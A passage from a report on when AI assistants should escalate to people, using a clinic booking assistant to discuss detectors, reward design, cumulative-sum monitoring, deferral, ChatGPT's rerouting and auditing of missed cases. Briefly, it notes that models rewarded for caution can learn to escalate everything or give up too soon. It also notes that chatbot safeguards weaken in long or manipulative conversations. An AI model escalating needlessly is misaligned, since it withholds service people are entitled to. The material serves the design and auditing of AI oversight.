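Fine-tuning worked better still. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on written examples of reading the accuracy from the signal, multiplying the error rate by the cost ratio, and comparing the result with 1. The trained model made the right choice in 100% of cases on a set of film preferences it had not trained on, at cost ratios from 2 to 50.

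The trained model had learned to apply a formula to two numbers in its prompt. When the researchers removed the accuracy signal, the model made up an accuracy figure, typically 75–85%, and its score fell to about 84% on the two data sets tested. That score overstates the model's ability, because a made-up figure in that range leads to the right choice whenever the cost ratio is very low or very high. At a ratio of 4, where the right choice depends on the accuracy, the score was between 48% and 68%.

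A message to the clinic doesn't come with the information that 99.5% of similar messages were harmless, or that an error on this one would be 500 times as bad as a call to the nurse. If the clinic had measured rates for different kinds of message, it could put them in the prompt and this training would be useful. The clinic would then be relying on its measurements to tell routine messages from dangerous ones, and the model would only do the arithmetic.

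### How models respond to stated penalties

Other researchers have tested whether models become more cautious when a prompt raises the penalty for a wrong answer. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that a range of models kept answering almost every question even when the penalty was so high that they should usually have declined. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reviews studies with more mixed results, in which some models declined more often as the stakes rose but still did not follow the best policy. In several of those studies, how the prompt offered the option to decline mattered more than the size of the penalty. Adding an "Unknown" answer option could be enough to change a model's behaviour.

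Training a model with a penalty for wrong answers seems to work better than stating the penalty to it. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) trains models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −λ for a wrong answer. A model that maximises this reward should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ), which is 90% for λ = 9. Models trained for one fixed penalty did better than a single model meant to adapt to any penalty.

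That is awkward for a clinic, where the right penalty varies by message. The clinic could train one assistant using a penalty high enough for emergencies, but the assistant would then be just as cautious about a parking question.

### Training data for stakes that nobody has stated

To learn which messages are dangerous, a model needs examples in which only the decisive detail changes. For the clinic, such a pair might be:

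- "Can I move my appointment to Thursday? My chest has been tight since this morning."
- "Can I move my appointment to Thursday? My schedule has been tight since this morning."

A model can't tell the two versions apart by their length, tone, request or use of the word "tight". A third version could mention chest tightness that a doctor has already investigated, so that the model doesn't learn to react to the word "chest" alone.

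Existing data sets partly meet this need. The two texts in each pair that GPT-4o wrote for the probe share a topic and style but describe entirely different events. The Gemini team trained its probes on "hard negatives", harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as a question about how a famous data breach happened. Security experts chose and labelled the single-message examples.

In *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking*, Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues (2026) used messages much closer to the clinic's. They trained models to pick the more urgent of two patient messages, then sorted an inbox by how many comparisons each message won. Training improved the sorting scores of 8-billion-parameter models by 15 to 16 points. The method avoids defining "urgent", on which clinicians often disagree. But it needs 435 comparisons for an inbox of 30 messages, and a ranking doesn't determine how far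 down the list the nurse has to read.

The same data set has six label levels and includes close calls, which are pairs only one level apart. Every model did worse on these pairs, which gives an idea of how much leaving out ambiguous cases can raise test scores. When nurses disagree about a message, the clinic could preserve the disagreement by training on the share who would want to see it, such as 0.6.

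However, Gatto's team selected messages that described symptoms with a sudden onset. The message about chest tightness would qualify only if the selection step picked up its second sentence, which the clinic's classifier missed. A training set for a booking assistant has to include ordinary administrative messages, most of which contain nothing alarming.

For most of their data, Gatto and colleagues based the labels on clinicians' replies to patients' messages. A language model assigned a message to the most urgent level if the clinician told the patient to go to an emergency department, and near the least urgent level if the clinician suggested self-care. This is better than asking a model how serious the text sounds, because the label reflects an expert's response to a real patient. But if the clinician overlooked something, the label repeats the mistake.

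Labels based on what later happened to the patient would correct some of these mistakes. They would also mark the message about chest tightness as low-stakes if the cause was a strained muscle, but this is not a problem if the model learns probabilities. If 2% of patients who wrote such messages had a serious heart condition, the model would learn to predict 2%, which is ten times the clinic's cut-off at a cost ratio of 500.

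A label based only on harm would mark a message as routine if the nurse sent the patient to hospital in time to prevent harm. The label should therefore count urgent treatment as well as harm.

### Rewards for asking and penalties for needless escalation

A model should learn to ask for the decisive fact when a message leaves it out. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, removed three to five necessary facts from each of 300 programming and database tasks and gave agents a tool for asking a simulated person. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks within three attempts when it had all the facts, but 39% when it had to notice the gaps and ask. GPT-5.4 fell from 86% to 17%. The test is severe because an agent must find every missing fact to pass. An agent that found each of four facts 70% of the time would pass only 24% of tasks.

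Trinh and colleagues then trained a 32-billion-parameter model to ask better questions. Each question that targeted a missing fact added 0.3 to the model's reward, and each irrelevant or repeated one subtracted 0.1. At the end, the model also received a reward equal to the share of missing facts it had found. After training, the model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also helped with programming tasks, and vice versa, though the tests had only 30 tasks of each kind.

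*When and What to Ask* (2026) uses harsher penalties, −2.0 for answering too early and −0.8 for a question that misses the point, and gives a reward of 0.8 to 1.0 for a question that targets the missing information. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) reports that, in a task of working out what a phrase referred to, one policy learned to ask in every ambiguous dialogue and in no unambiguous one. Another method in the same tests asked questions but was slightly less accurate than a system that never asked.

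These reward schemes would need changes to suit the clinic. If a useful question earns 0.3 and a useless one loses 0.1, then, leaving aside the final reward, asking raises the expected reward only when the question has more than a 25% chance of finding something. A question about symptoms would find something critical in perhaps 1 in 1,000 bookings, so the assistant would learn not to ask. If the penalty for each question is 0.2 times the penalty for an escalation, as in the earlier example, the reward for finding a critical fact has to be more than about 200 times the escalation penalty to make asking worthwhile.

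Rewarding information does not solve this either. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) rewards a question by how much the reply raises the log probability that a fixed model gives to the right answer. Raising that probability from 20% to 80% gives a gain of log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. At the clinic, the right decision is nearly always to make the booking, and a patient who says they feel fine raises its probability from 99.9% to almost 100%, a gain of about 0.001. The rare patient who reports chest tightness would produce a large gain, but the method caps it at 2, so the average reward per question stays tiny. The clinic would have to multiply the reward by the harm the answer helps avoid.

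A model rewarded for caution can also learn to escalate everything. *Honesty over Accuracy* does not penalize declining to answer, and leaves penalties for needless caution to future work. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) at least measures needless caution. It gives coding agents some faults they can repair and some they cannot, and counts how often they carry on uselessly and how often they hand over too soon. The clinic could test its assistant in the same way, using simulated patients, some with serious symptoms and some with trivial ones.

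The penalty should depend on who has to respond. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several agents whose questions wait for the same person, so one needless question delays answers to the others. A question to the patient adds nothing to the nurse's queue, so it should carry a smaller penalty than an escalation.

Rare emergencies also make training harder. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a random batch of 500 messages has a 61% chance of containing no critical message, and in such a batch every escalation looks like a mistake. The clinic can add more critical examples, as in the balanced data sets, but the model will then overestimate the danger in real messages. If half the training messages were critical, a well-calibrated score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. Real messages include 999 routine ones for each critical one, so the odds shrink to 9 to 999, or about a 0.9% chance of danger.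 If missing an emergency is 500 times as bad as escalating a routine message, the clinic should escalate any message that scores above about 67%.

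## Reassessing a task while it is being handled

Even a well-trained detector can classify only the text it has received. If a patient writes at 9am and develops chest tightness at noon, the clinic can catch the emergency only by reassessing the task.

Checking each new message helps only if the check also considers the earlier ones. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes conversations in which every message passes a safety check on its own while the conversation as a whole becomes unsafe.

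Long tasks also give an AI agent more chances to go wrong. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* calculates that if each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, about 90% of 10-step tasks succeed, but only 37% of 100-step tasks do. Even when a router is right to trust an agent with the first step, it has little evidence about how the agent will do on the hundredth.

### When to look again

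The clinic could reassess a task at every step, at fixed checkpoints, or when a particular event occurs:

| Schedule | At the clinic | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | A detector rereads the conversation after each message | Many chances for a false alarm |
| Fixed checkpoints | The assistant texts the patient at 1pm and 5pm to ask how they feel | A change just after 1pm waits until 5pm |
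| On an event | A check runs when the patient reports something new, or before the assistant cancels anything | Something has to recognise the event |

If each check wrongly flags 2% of routine conversations and the errors are independent, two checks will flag 4% of them and ten checks will flag 18%. The real increase would be smaller, because a detector that misclassifies a sentence once will probably misclassify it again.

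Of the three methods, only checkpoints work when the patient stops writing. But if checks are four hours apart, a change that could come at any moment goes unnoticed for two hours on average. That delay is acceptable for a question about a biopsy follow-up but far too long for a heart attack.

Triggers for reassessment are harder to define when they depend on what the patient writes, since a router can fail to detect a new symptom as easily as an old one. Actions that are hard to undo are much more reliable triggers. The clinic knows in advance that cancelling an appointment is hard to undo, so it can require a check before every cancellation without recognising any symptom.

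The timing of that check matters because the same risk can call for different responses. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* points out that two tasks may be equally likely to fail when only one of them is still recoverable. Even an accurate warning does little to help the patient if it arrives after the assistant has given away the week's last blood-test slot.

*ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) tested reassessment at every step. A small language model proposes each action, and a larger model takes over for that step if the small model's word probabilities show too much uncertainty. On 400 simulated household tasks, the small model (Qwen3-80B) succeeded 68.3% of the time alone, the larger model (GPT-5.2) 78.3% alone, and the two together 80.8%. Across the tests, deferring about 15% of decisions to the larger model was enough to match its performance.

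However, handing over steps at random succeeded 77.0% of the time, so most of the gain came from regular help rather than from choosing when to get it. The method also responds to uncertainty rather than stakes, so it might let a confident model cancel the blood test.

A clinic could combine schedules by running a lightweight detector on every message, requiring a check before any cancellation, and sending timed texts only to patients who are likely to get worse, such as those who recently had heart surgery.

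### Adding up weak signs

A detector that runs on every message needs some way to combine the results. The *cumulative sum test* does this with a running total. Each message gets an evidence score, which is positive if the message suggests danger and negative if it is reassuring. The system adds the score to the total, resets the total to zero if it would fall below zero, and escalates when the total passes a limit:

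new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + score)

Here is an invented conversation with a limit of 2.5:

| Patient's message | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| "Can I move my appointment to Thursday?" | −1.0 | 0 |
| "Any time in the morning is fine." | −0.5 | 0 |
| "Is there a lift? I'm struggling with stairs today." | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| "Sorry, I had to lie down for a bit." | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| "10:20 is OK. I feel a bit sick, so I may be slow to reply." | 1.1 | 2.8 |

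The total passes the limit at the fifth message, though no single message comes close to it. The floor at zero is essential because a patient who was well at 9am should not need extra symptoms at noon to pass the limit. Without the floor, the two ordinary messages at the start would offset the later ones, the total would end at 1.3, and the assistant would book the appointment.

*SafeDream* (2026), which uses the test to detect attempts to manipulate chatbots, traces it to a 1954 paper by Page. The system scores each message by converting a detector's estimated risk to log-odds and subtracting the average for harmless conversations. Subtracting somewhat more than the average would reduce false alarms. If harmless scores average zero, chance variation will push the total over the limit fairly soon in a long conversation.

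Raising the limit reduces false alarms but delays the real ones. Suppose a message scores +1 if it contains a worrying hint and −1 if it doesn't. Hints appear in 10% of messages from patients who are well and 70% of messages from patients who are getting worse. Starting from a total of zero, the average number of messages before an alarm is:

| Limit | Patient is well (false alarm) | Patient is getting worse (real alarm) |
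|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 110 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 1,020 | 5.8 |
| 4 | 9,220 | 8.2 |

Raising the limit by 1 delays a real alarm by two or three messages but makes false alarms about ten times rarer. This trade-off works very well for a system with a long stream of data, but less well for a booking assistant, because many conversations will end before the sixth message. The clinic could set a low limit, or it could carry the total over to the patient's next conversation.

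*SafeDream* cites a 1986 proof by Moustakides that no other test has a shorter delay for the same false alarm rate. The proof assumes that scores are independent and that their distributions before and after the change are known. Scores from a patient's messages are not independent. For example, someone with a stomach bug may mention both lying down and feeling sick, and the test would count one harmless cause twice.

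*SafeDream* defines a grey zone below the limit, where the system gathers more evidence before deciding. At a total of 1.7, the booking assistant could ask whether the patient feels unwell, which might let it decide one message earlier. A message that is alarming by itself should still trigger escalation at once, so the cumulative test supplements a single-message detector rather than replacing it.

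### Escalating now or one step later

The running total measures evidence but leaves out the harm of waiting for more. Suppose two patients each have a 1% chance of being in danger, an escalation has a loss of 1, and a missed emergency has a loss of 500. The threshold rule would escalate both now, for a loss of 1 each. Suppose we instead wait for each patient's next reply, and assume for simplicity that it will reveal for certain whether the patient is in danger. If *d* is the extra loss from the delay for a patient in danger, waiting has an average loss of 0.01 × (1 + *d*) per patient.

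For a possible wound infection, an hour's delay might cause a loss of 20, so the expected loss from waiting is 0.21 and the assistant should wait. For a possible heart attack, the delay might cause a loss of 200, so the expected loss is 2.01 and the assistant should escalate now. The two patients are equally likely to be in danger, so the decisions differ only because of the harm an hour's delay could do. The right decision also depends on whether patients reply. If a fifth of patients in danger never reply and the assistant treats silence as good news, the expected loss from waiting is 1.17 even for the infection.

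Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, turned this comparison into a method for learning from past records. Earlier methods for learning to defer treated each decision separately. At every step, theirs compares two futures:

1. The expert acts now, which costs *c*, and either the model or the expert acts at each later step.
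2. The model acts now, and the expert can take over from the next step onwards.

The method estimates the long-term outcome of each option, working backwards from the last step. Because nobody knows exactly how patients will respond to treatment, it repeats the comparison under many plausible models of how their condition changes. It defers to the expert if having the expert act now leads to a better outcome in more than a chosen share of those models.

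One test shows why looking ahead matters. A simulated patient moved through eight states in 15 steps, and one late state was harmful. The model's choices in three earlier states made the harmful one more likely. The new method deferred in those three states, while a version that considered only immediate results deferred after the patient had already reached the harmful state.

The researchers also used a diabetes simulator and records of 32,960 people with HIV. Higher scores are better, each row has its own scale, and the percentages show how often each method deferred:

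| Test | Looks ahead | Mozannar and Sontag's method | Expert always acts | Model always acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 8.0 (51%) | 6.4 (47%) | 5.5 | −1.8 |
| Diabetes simulator | 36.9 (40%) | −15.2 (1%) | 34.2 | 13.2 |
| HIV, first case | 14.8 (34%) | 3.8 (29%) | 14.1 | 5.8 |
| HIV, second case | 8.8 (46%) | 4.7 (42%) | 5.6 | 3.3 |

The method scored higher than the expert because it used the model where the model was better, though the difference in the first HIV case is within the margin of error. The advantage of looking ahead depends on how slowly harm appears. In the diabetes simulator, where treatment takes effect quickly, the version that considered only immediate results scored 36.8. No patients were treated under the new rule, and the "expert" in the simulator was a learned policy.

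In the clinic's blood thinner case, cancelling the blood test does no visible harm that day, so a rule based on immediate results would let the assistant cancel it. The clinic would need records that follow patients for weeks to detect any harm.

Later work applies the same reasoning to language models. Shaikh treats escalation in the middle of a task as an *optimal stopping* problem, in which each step offers a choice between stopping now and paying for one more look. A simple version compares escalating now with finishing the task alone. It escalates when the chance of success is below

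*q* − *c_l*/*c_w* + (remaining steps × cost per step)/*c_w*,

where *q* is the expert's accuracy, as before. With *q* at 95% and a cost ratio of 100, the threshold is 94% at the last step. If 40 steps remain and each costs 0.05 escalations, it is 96%, because escalating now also saves the work.

This version undervalues waiting, because the model could continue for one more step and escalate then. On average, the next piece of evidence leaves the estimated chance of success unchanged, but it is valuable because it can change the decision. The best threshold is therefore never higher than the simple one, and is often lower.

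Shaikh relates the problem to Wald's sequential test, which collects evidence until the total passes an upper or lower limit. Page's cumulative sum amounts to running that test and restarting it whenever the total falls to zero.

In a trial with a small coding model that could hand over to a larger one, escalating partway through worked better than waiting to judge the finished answer, at the same cost. The trial used a fixed threshold, so it supports early escalation but doesn't test the optimal stopping rule. Shaikh also proves that how much is lost by using an estimated chance of success instead of the true one depends on how well calibrated the estimate is. A model that is confidently wrong will keep working no matter how well designed the stopping rule is.

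### Late handovers at Alibaba

The best field evidence on handing over a task partway through comes from customer service. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that Alibaba ran on its shopping site Taobao in August 2024. It covered 647 workers and 680,676 chats. Alibaba randomly chose 302 of the workers to supervise an AI agent, which answered standard requests while the workers continued to handle everything else. The other 345 workers handled all their chats themselves.

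On the standard requests, introducing the AI lowered customers' ratings by 0.41 points on a five-point scale but did not clearly change how often they came back about the same problem within a week. Ratings for the supervisors' other chats rose by 0.09 points, and Wang and colleagues found that supervisors switched away from these chats less often. Across all chats, there was no clear change in ratings or repeat contacts.

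The AI handled 11,069 chats under supervision. An algorithm escalated some because the request was beyond the AI, and others because the customer seemed frustrated or doubtful. Supervisors could also step in on their own judgement. Each group is compared here with similar chats that workers in the other group handled from start to finish:

| Reason for escalation | Share of chats | Length | Rating | Repeat contacts |
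|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 44.1% | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Customer frustration | 8.6% | 50% longer | −0.928 | +6.0 points |
| Supervisor's decision | 12.3% | 10% longer | −0.524 | −3.2 points (weak evidence) |
| Not escalated | 35.0% | 48% shorter | −0.858 | No clear change |

Wang and colleagues report a 64.6% change in length for the last group, but their model uses the logarithm of length, and converting its coefficient properly gives 48%.

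Chats escalated because of customer frustration reached workers late. Judging by the averages, the AI had exchanged about seven rounds of messages with these customers, compared with three or four in the other escalated chats. Workers then put in less effort. They sent an average of 8.9 messages, compared with 10.0 after a technical escalation, and they were slower to reply and less likely to seek information or propose solutions. They showed about as much empathy as in other chats. Wang and colleagues think workers gave up on customers who seemed impossible to win back, and that earlier handovers would have prevented some of this drop in effort.

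This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it doesn't come from random assignment. Alibaba randomized which workers had the AI, but whether, when and why a chat was escalated depended on how the conversation went. The comparison by escalation type instead matches each chat to a similar one, using twelve characteristics of the chat, the customer and the worker. Customers in the comparison group can have the same kind of problem, but they never dealt with the AI, so matching can't identify which of them would also have lost patience with it. Customers who are easily frustrated may give low ratings and come back more often no matter when a person takes over.

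The ratings are also weaker evidence of bad timing than the rise in repeat contacts, which appeared only after escalations for frustration. Ratings fell by 0.858 points in chats that nobody escalated, almost as much as in those escalated for frustration, so much of the fall may reflect a dislike of talking to an AI.

Pay may also have contributed. Workers earned a quality bonus on their ordinary chats but a flat rate on the ones the AI could handle, so they had little financial reason to try to satisfy an angry customer. This pay arrangement applied to every type of escalation, so it can't by itself explain the differences between them, but it could have made workers more willing to abandon difficult cases.

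To measure the effect of timing, Alibaba could randomize the level of frustration at which the algorithm calls a worker. A clinic could do the same with the limit on its running total, within a range its nurses consider safe. Until someone does this, the study is good evidence that late handovers go badly, but weaker evidence that lateness is the cause.

### How ChatGPT reroutes conversations

The same problem occurs in consumer chatbots on a much larger scale, often with nobody supervising. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The chatbot might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, then give an answer that breaks its own rules many messages later, so a single check at the start would find nothing wrong.

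A week later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that some conversations with signs of acute distress would soon go to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. Reasoning models take longer to work through the context before they answer. Later that month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained that the system chooses a model for each message and that any switch is temporary (quoted in Willison, 2025).

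This approach reassesses the task at every step and uses a more capable model, rather than a person, as the handler. In its August statement, OpenAI described human review for users who seem to be planning to harm others, but said that, for privacy reasons, it was not referring self-harm cases to the police.

A false alarm wastes far less when it switches models than when it takes up a nurse's time, so a router can raise many more of them, though not an unlimited number. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reports complaints from paying users that the switches were hard to notice and impossible to turn off. Such complaints are likely because few messages warrant a switch. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. A router that caught 90% of these and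 wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would raise about 22 false alarms for each correct one.

OpenAI published the first measurements in the same October statement. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, an updated GPT-5's responses met the company's standards 91% of the time, up from 77%. In long conversations OpenAI selected as likely to cause failures, its latest models stayed above 95%.

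In May 2026, OpenAI extended the idea beyond a single conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", which are short notes about earlier warning signs that the system keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious concern. They do for separate chats what a running total does for separate messages. OpenAI reports these improvements in the rate of safe responses:

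| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Danger emerges within one long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Danger emerges across several conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% | 52% |

OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%. In ordinary conversations, users showed no meaningful preference between responses with and without the summaries, which suggests that the extra caution did not affect routine chats.

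OpenAI ran these tests itself, and they measure the whole system's responses rather than how often the router switches at the right moment. In the outside experiment that spread five signs of distress through an everyday conversation, GPT-5.5 met the support workers' standard only 3% of the time. OpenAI's tests focused on acute danger, so the results are compatible, but they suggest faint signs remain a weakness.

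### Reversible first steps

Reassessment helps only while there is still time to change course. A clinic can preserve that time by limiting the assistant to reversible actions until the stakes are clearer. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* describes a related approach called *capability gating*, in which the system allows or withholds whole classes of irreversible actions according to the level of risk, instead of judging each proposed action separately. Such a crude limit can prevent the worst outcomes even when the model's confidence is badly calibrated.

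Most of the booking assistant's actions have a version that it can reverse:

| Action | Reversible version | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Move an appointment | Book the new slot and hold the old one for two hours | Nobody else can take the old slot |
| Cancel a follow-up | Record a request to cancel, which takes effect when a nurse agrees | The nurse has more to read |
| Close the conversation | Leave it open and ask that afternoon how the patient feels | Patients get an extra message |

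A hold only delays a cancellation unless the clinic takes a second look during it. Whether the hold is worthwhile depends on how likely the clinic is to discover a mistake in that time. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 cancellations is a dangerous mistake, as harmful as 500 escalations. Holding every cancelled slot for two hours leaves 10 slots per 1,000 unused, and each unused slot is as harmful as 5 escalations, for a total of 50. If the clinic discovers the mistake within the two hours 40% of the time, the hold prevents harm equal to 200 escalations. If it discovers the mistake only 5% of the time, the hold prevents harm equal to 25, which is less than the 50 it causes.

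Some options disappear during the wait. *When to Commit and When to Defer* (2026) proves that, in decisions of this kind, it is safe to postpone any lasting option that is worth no more than the best expiring one. For the patient on the blood thinner, the week's last blood-test slot will soon be gone, while an ordinary check-up can be booked at any time. The assistant should therefore hold the blood-test slot first.

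Delay can also be irreversible. If the patient's chest is tight, keeping both appointments open while waiting for more information uses up the minutes when treatment works best. Telling the patient to ring 999 can't be undone either, but a needless call usually does much less harm than a late one. The clinic should therefore judge a cautious first step by what it does to the patient as well as by whether the software can reverse it. The assistant can delete a Thursday booking, but a patient who has read "You're all set for Thursday" may already have decided the tightness can wait.

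## Auditing an escalation rule

Some serious messages will get past the clinic's detector, checkpoints and reversible bookings, however carefully it designs them. The clinic's records won't show how many, because the nurse reads the messages that the router escalates and notes what each one turned out to be, but hardly anyone reads the rest.

In the earlier table of 10,000 messages, the router missed 2 high-stakes messages, and the log lists them as completed bookings. A manager who relies on the log will count 200 false alarms and no misses, and may well decide that the router should escalate less.

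### Outcomes that nobody observes

Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem, in which an earlier decision determines which outcomes are observed. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains it with bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, nobody can find out whether that person would have missed the court date or committed another crime. A tool that predicts these outcomes can learn only from the defendants whom judges released. The clinic's router creates the same gap whenever it lets the assistant handle a message.

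Retraining the router on its own log can make its blind spots permanent. Suppose a few patients each month write that it feels as if someone is sitting on them, and the router misses them all. The log labels these messages as bookings, so the next model learns that the phrase is harmless, and each month of new data strengthens that association. If the clinic tests the new model against the same log, the model will appear to miss nothing. DWP's tool for urgent messages similarly inherited the gaps in its staff's keyword list.

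The clinic could instead train only on messages that the nurse has read, but the model could then do worse than guessing on unread messages. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, found a similar problem in three models that read electrocardiograms (ECGs). They trained the models on patients whom doctors had sent for an invasive heart test, to predict who would then get a stent or bypass surgery. Among tested patients, the models had an AUROC of 0.740 to 0.770. The researchers then applied the models to 65,854 emergency visits by untested patients and checked for serious cardiovascular events in the next 30 days. The AUROC was 0.381 to 0.478, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the patients whom the models rated safer tended to do worse.

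This is probably because doctors who test a patient with a normal ECG usually have another reason to worry, such as symptoms or a blood test. Tested patients with normal ECGs are thus unusually ill, and a model trained only on tested patients learns to treat a normal ECG as a warning sign. A model trained to predict unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal, had an AUROC of only 0.310 among untested patients. Models trained to predict heart attacks, which are more likely to change the ECG, reached 0.680 to 0.709. The outcome used for untested patients is an imperfect proxy for missed heart disease, but it was the same for all of these models, so it doesn't easily explain why only some ranked patients backwards.

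Something similar could happen at the clinic if a receptionist escalated bare requests to move an appointment only when the patient had also phoned and sounded breathless. Most of the bare requests the nurse read would then be serious, and a model trained on them would learn to escalate bare requests, which are the least informative messages in the inbox.

Statistical corrections require certain conditions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives exact estimates only if the decision was based entirely on recorded information and every kind of case had some chance of being observed. Otherwise, the data may only narrow the answer to a range. The clinic's router uses just the message text, which the clinic can keep, so it meets the first condition. It fails the second because messages below the threshold never reach the nurse. The clinic can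 fix this by sending the nurse a random sample of unescalated messages.

### How many random checks are enough

Suppose the router has left 100,000 messages with the assistant, and the nurse reads a random 1,000 of them and finds none that are critical. If *p* is the share of all these messages that are critical, the chance of finding none in the sample is (1 − *p*)^1000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 in 1,000. The clinic can therefore set a 95% upper limit of about 300 missed critical messages among the 100,000.

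| Messages checked, none critical | Upper limit on missed messages | Reading time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 | 17 hours |
| 3,000 | 100 | 50 hours |
| 10,000 | 30 | 167 hours |
| 30,000 | 10 | 500 hours |

Because 30,000 is such a large part of the 100,000, a sample of about 25,000 is enough under an exact calculation. But finding even one critical message in a sample of 30,000 would raise the limit again, to about 16.

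A limit of 300 missed critical messages is not very reassuring. If the router escalated 80 critical messages over the same period, its sensitivity could be anywhere from 21% to 100%. If it missed 20, its sensitivity would be 80%, but a random sample of 1,000 messages would contain none of those 20 about 82% of the time.

To find stakes that patients did not mention in their messages, the clinic would have to contact some of the sampled patients and ask how they are, on the same day, while the answers can still help them.

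### Checking high scores more often

A router that gives each message a score offers a cheaper way to find misses, since the messages just below the threshold are more likely to be critical than those far below it. The clinic could check 20% of the 5,000 highest-scored unescalated messages and 1% of the other 95,000. To estimate the total, it divides the number of misses it finds in each group by the share it checked:

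| Unescalated messages | Checked | Critical messages found | Estimated total | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 with the highest scores | 1,000 | 8 | 8 ÷ 0.20 = 40 | About 20 to 75 |
| Other 95,000 | 950 | 1 | 1 ÷ 0.01 = 100 | About 3 to 555 |

One message in the sample accounts for 100 of the estimated 140 missed messages. The estimate would have been 40 if the sample had left that message out, and 240 if it had included another like it. That message accounts for about 98% of the estimate's variance, and the true total could plausibly be from about 25 to 600. A clinic that reported "140 misses" without this range would mislead its managers.

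The single find is worth keeping even if it looks like a fluke, because it is the only evidence about 95% of the unescalated messages. It is also worth reading closely, because a critical message with a very low score suggests a kind of danger that the router can't detect at all.

The clinic should divide its checks according to whether it wants to help patients or count misses. The high-scored group yields one critical message per 125 checks, compared with one per 950 in the rest, so a nurse who wants to find patients in danger should read the high-scored messages. For an accurate count, the clinic should put about 1,700 of its 1,950 checks into the lower-scored group. This would reduce the standard error only from about 100 to about 80, so a much better estimate requires more checks.

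A language model could read all 100,000 messages first and rank them for the nurse better than the router's scores do. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for testing whether an error rate is above a set limit. For each item, the method chooses whether to ask an AI judge, a person, or the AI first and then a person. In numerical experiments, it cost up to 39% less than the cheaper of using only people or only AI. The nurse would still have to check some of the messages the AI judge cleared, because the judge may miss the same cases as the router.

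### Elusion tests in legal document review

Lawyers have a similar problem when they must hand over every relevant document from a collection of millions for a court case. They use search terms or a trained model to choose which documents people will read, and set the rest aside as the *null set*. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, describe a 1985 study in which lawyers and paralegals searched a collection of documents about a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones. On average they had found 20%. Because 79% of the documents they retrieved were relevant, the search looked successful to anyone who checked only those documents.

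An *elusion test* checks the null set, the documents that nobody plans to produce or review. *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, from ACEDS, a professional body for e-discovery specialists, defines the sample as a random draw from all of these documents. The share of relevant documents in the sample is the *elusion rate*. Courts sometimes require the test. In a patent dispute over a neck-worn fan, which the law firm Sidley describes, the two sides disagreed about whether the plaintiff had handed over all its relevant emails. A stipulated order made the plaintiff redo part of its production and run an elusion test.

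A low elusion rate, like a low error rate, can hide a poor search when relevant items are rare. If 20 critical messages are among the clinic's 100,000 unescalated ones, the elusion rate is 0.02% whether the router escalated 80 other critical messages and missed 20% of the total, or escalated only 5 and missed 80%. The auditor should therefore compare the estimated number of misses with the number of critical messages that the router caught. Relativity's *Project Validation and Elusion Testing*, a manual for review software, recommends a version of the test that samples the whole collection and also estimates *recall*, the lawyers' term for sensitivity. Sampling the whole collection would work badly at the clinic because a random sample of 1,000 messages contains only one critical message on average.

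ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that an elusion sample alone can overestimate recall, and advises also sampling the documents that reviewers have already read. A document that a reviewer wrongly dismissed is not in the null set, so the elusion sample can't include it. At the clinic, sampling only the messages that weren't escalated would likewise miss a serious one that the nurse opened and closed as routine. A second nurse should reread some of the dismissed escalations without knowing what the first nurse decided.

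### Below-the-line tests in banks

Banks use software to flag transactions that might be money laundering. An investigator reviews each alert and decides whether to file a *suspicious activity report* with the authorities. In a *below-the-line* or *below-threshold* test, investigators also review a sample of transactions that fell just short of an alert. If many are suspicious, the threshold is too high. BankersOnline's *Standards for effective AML transaction testing* (2019) notes that American bank examiners test transactions both above and below the threshold.

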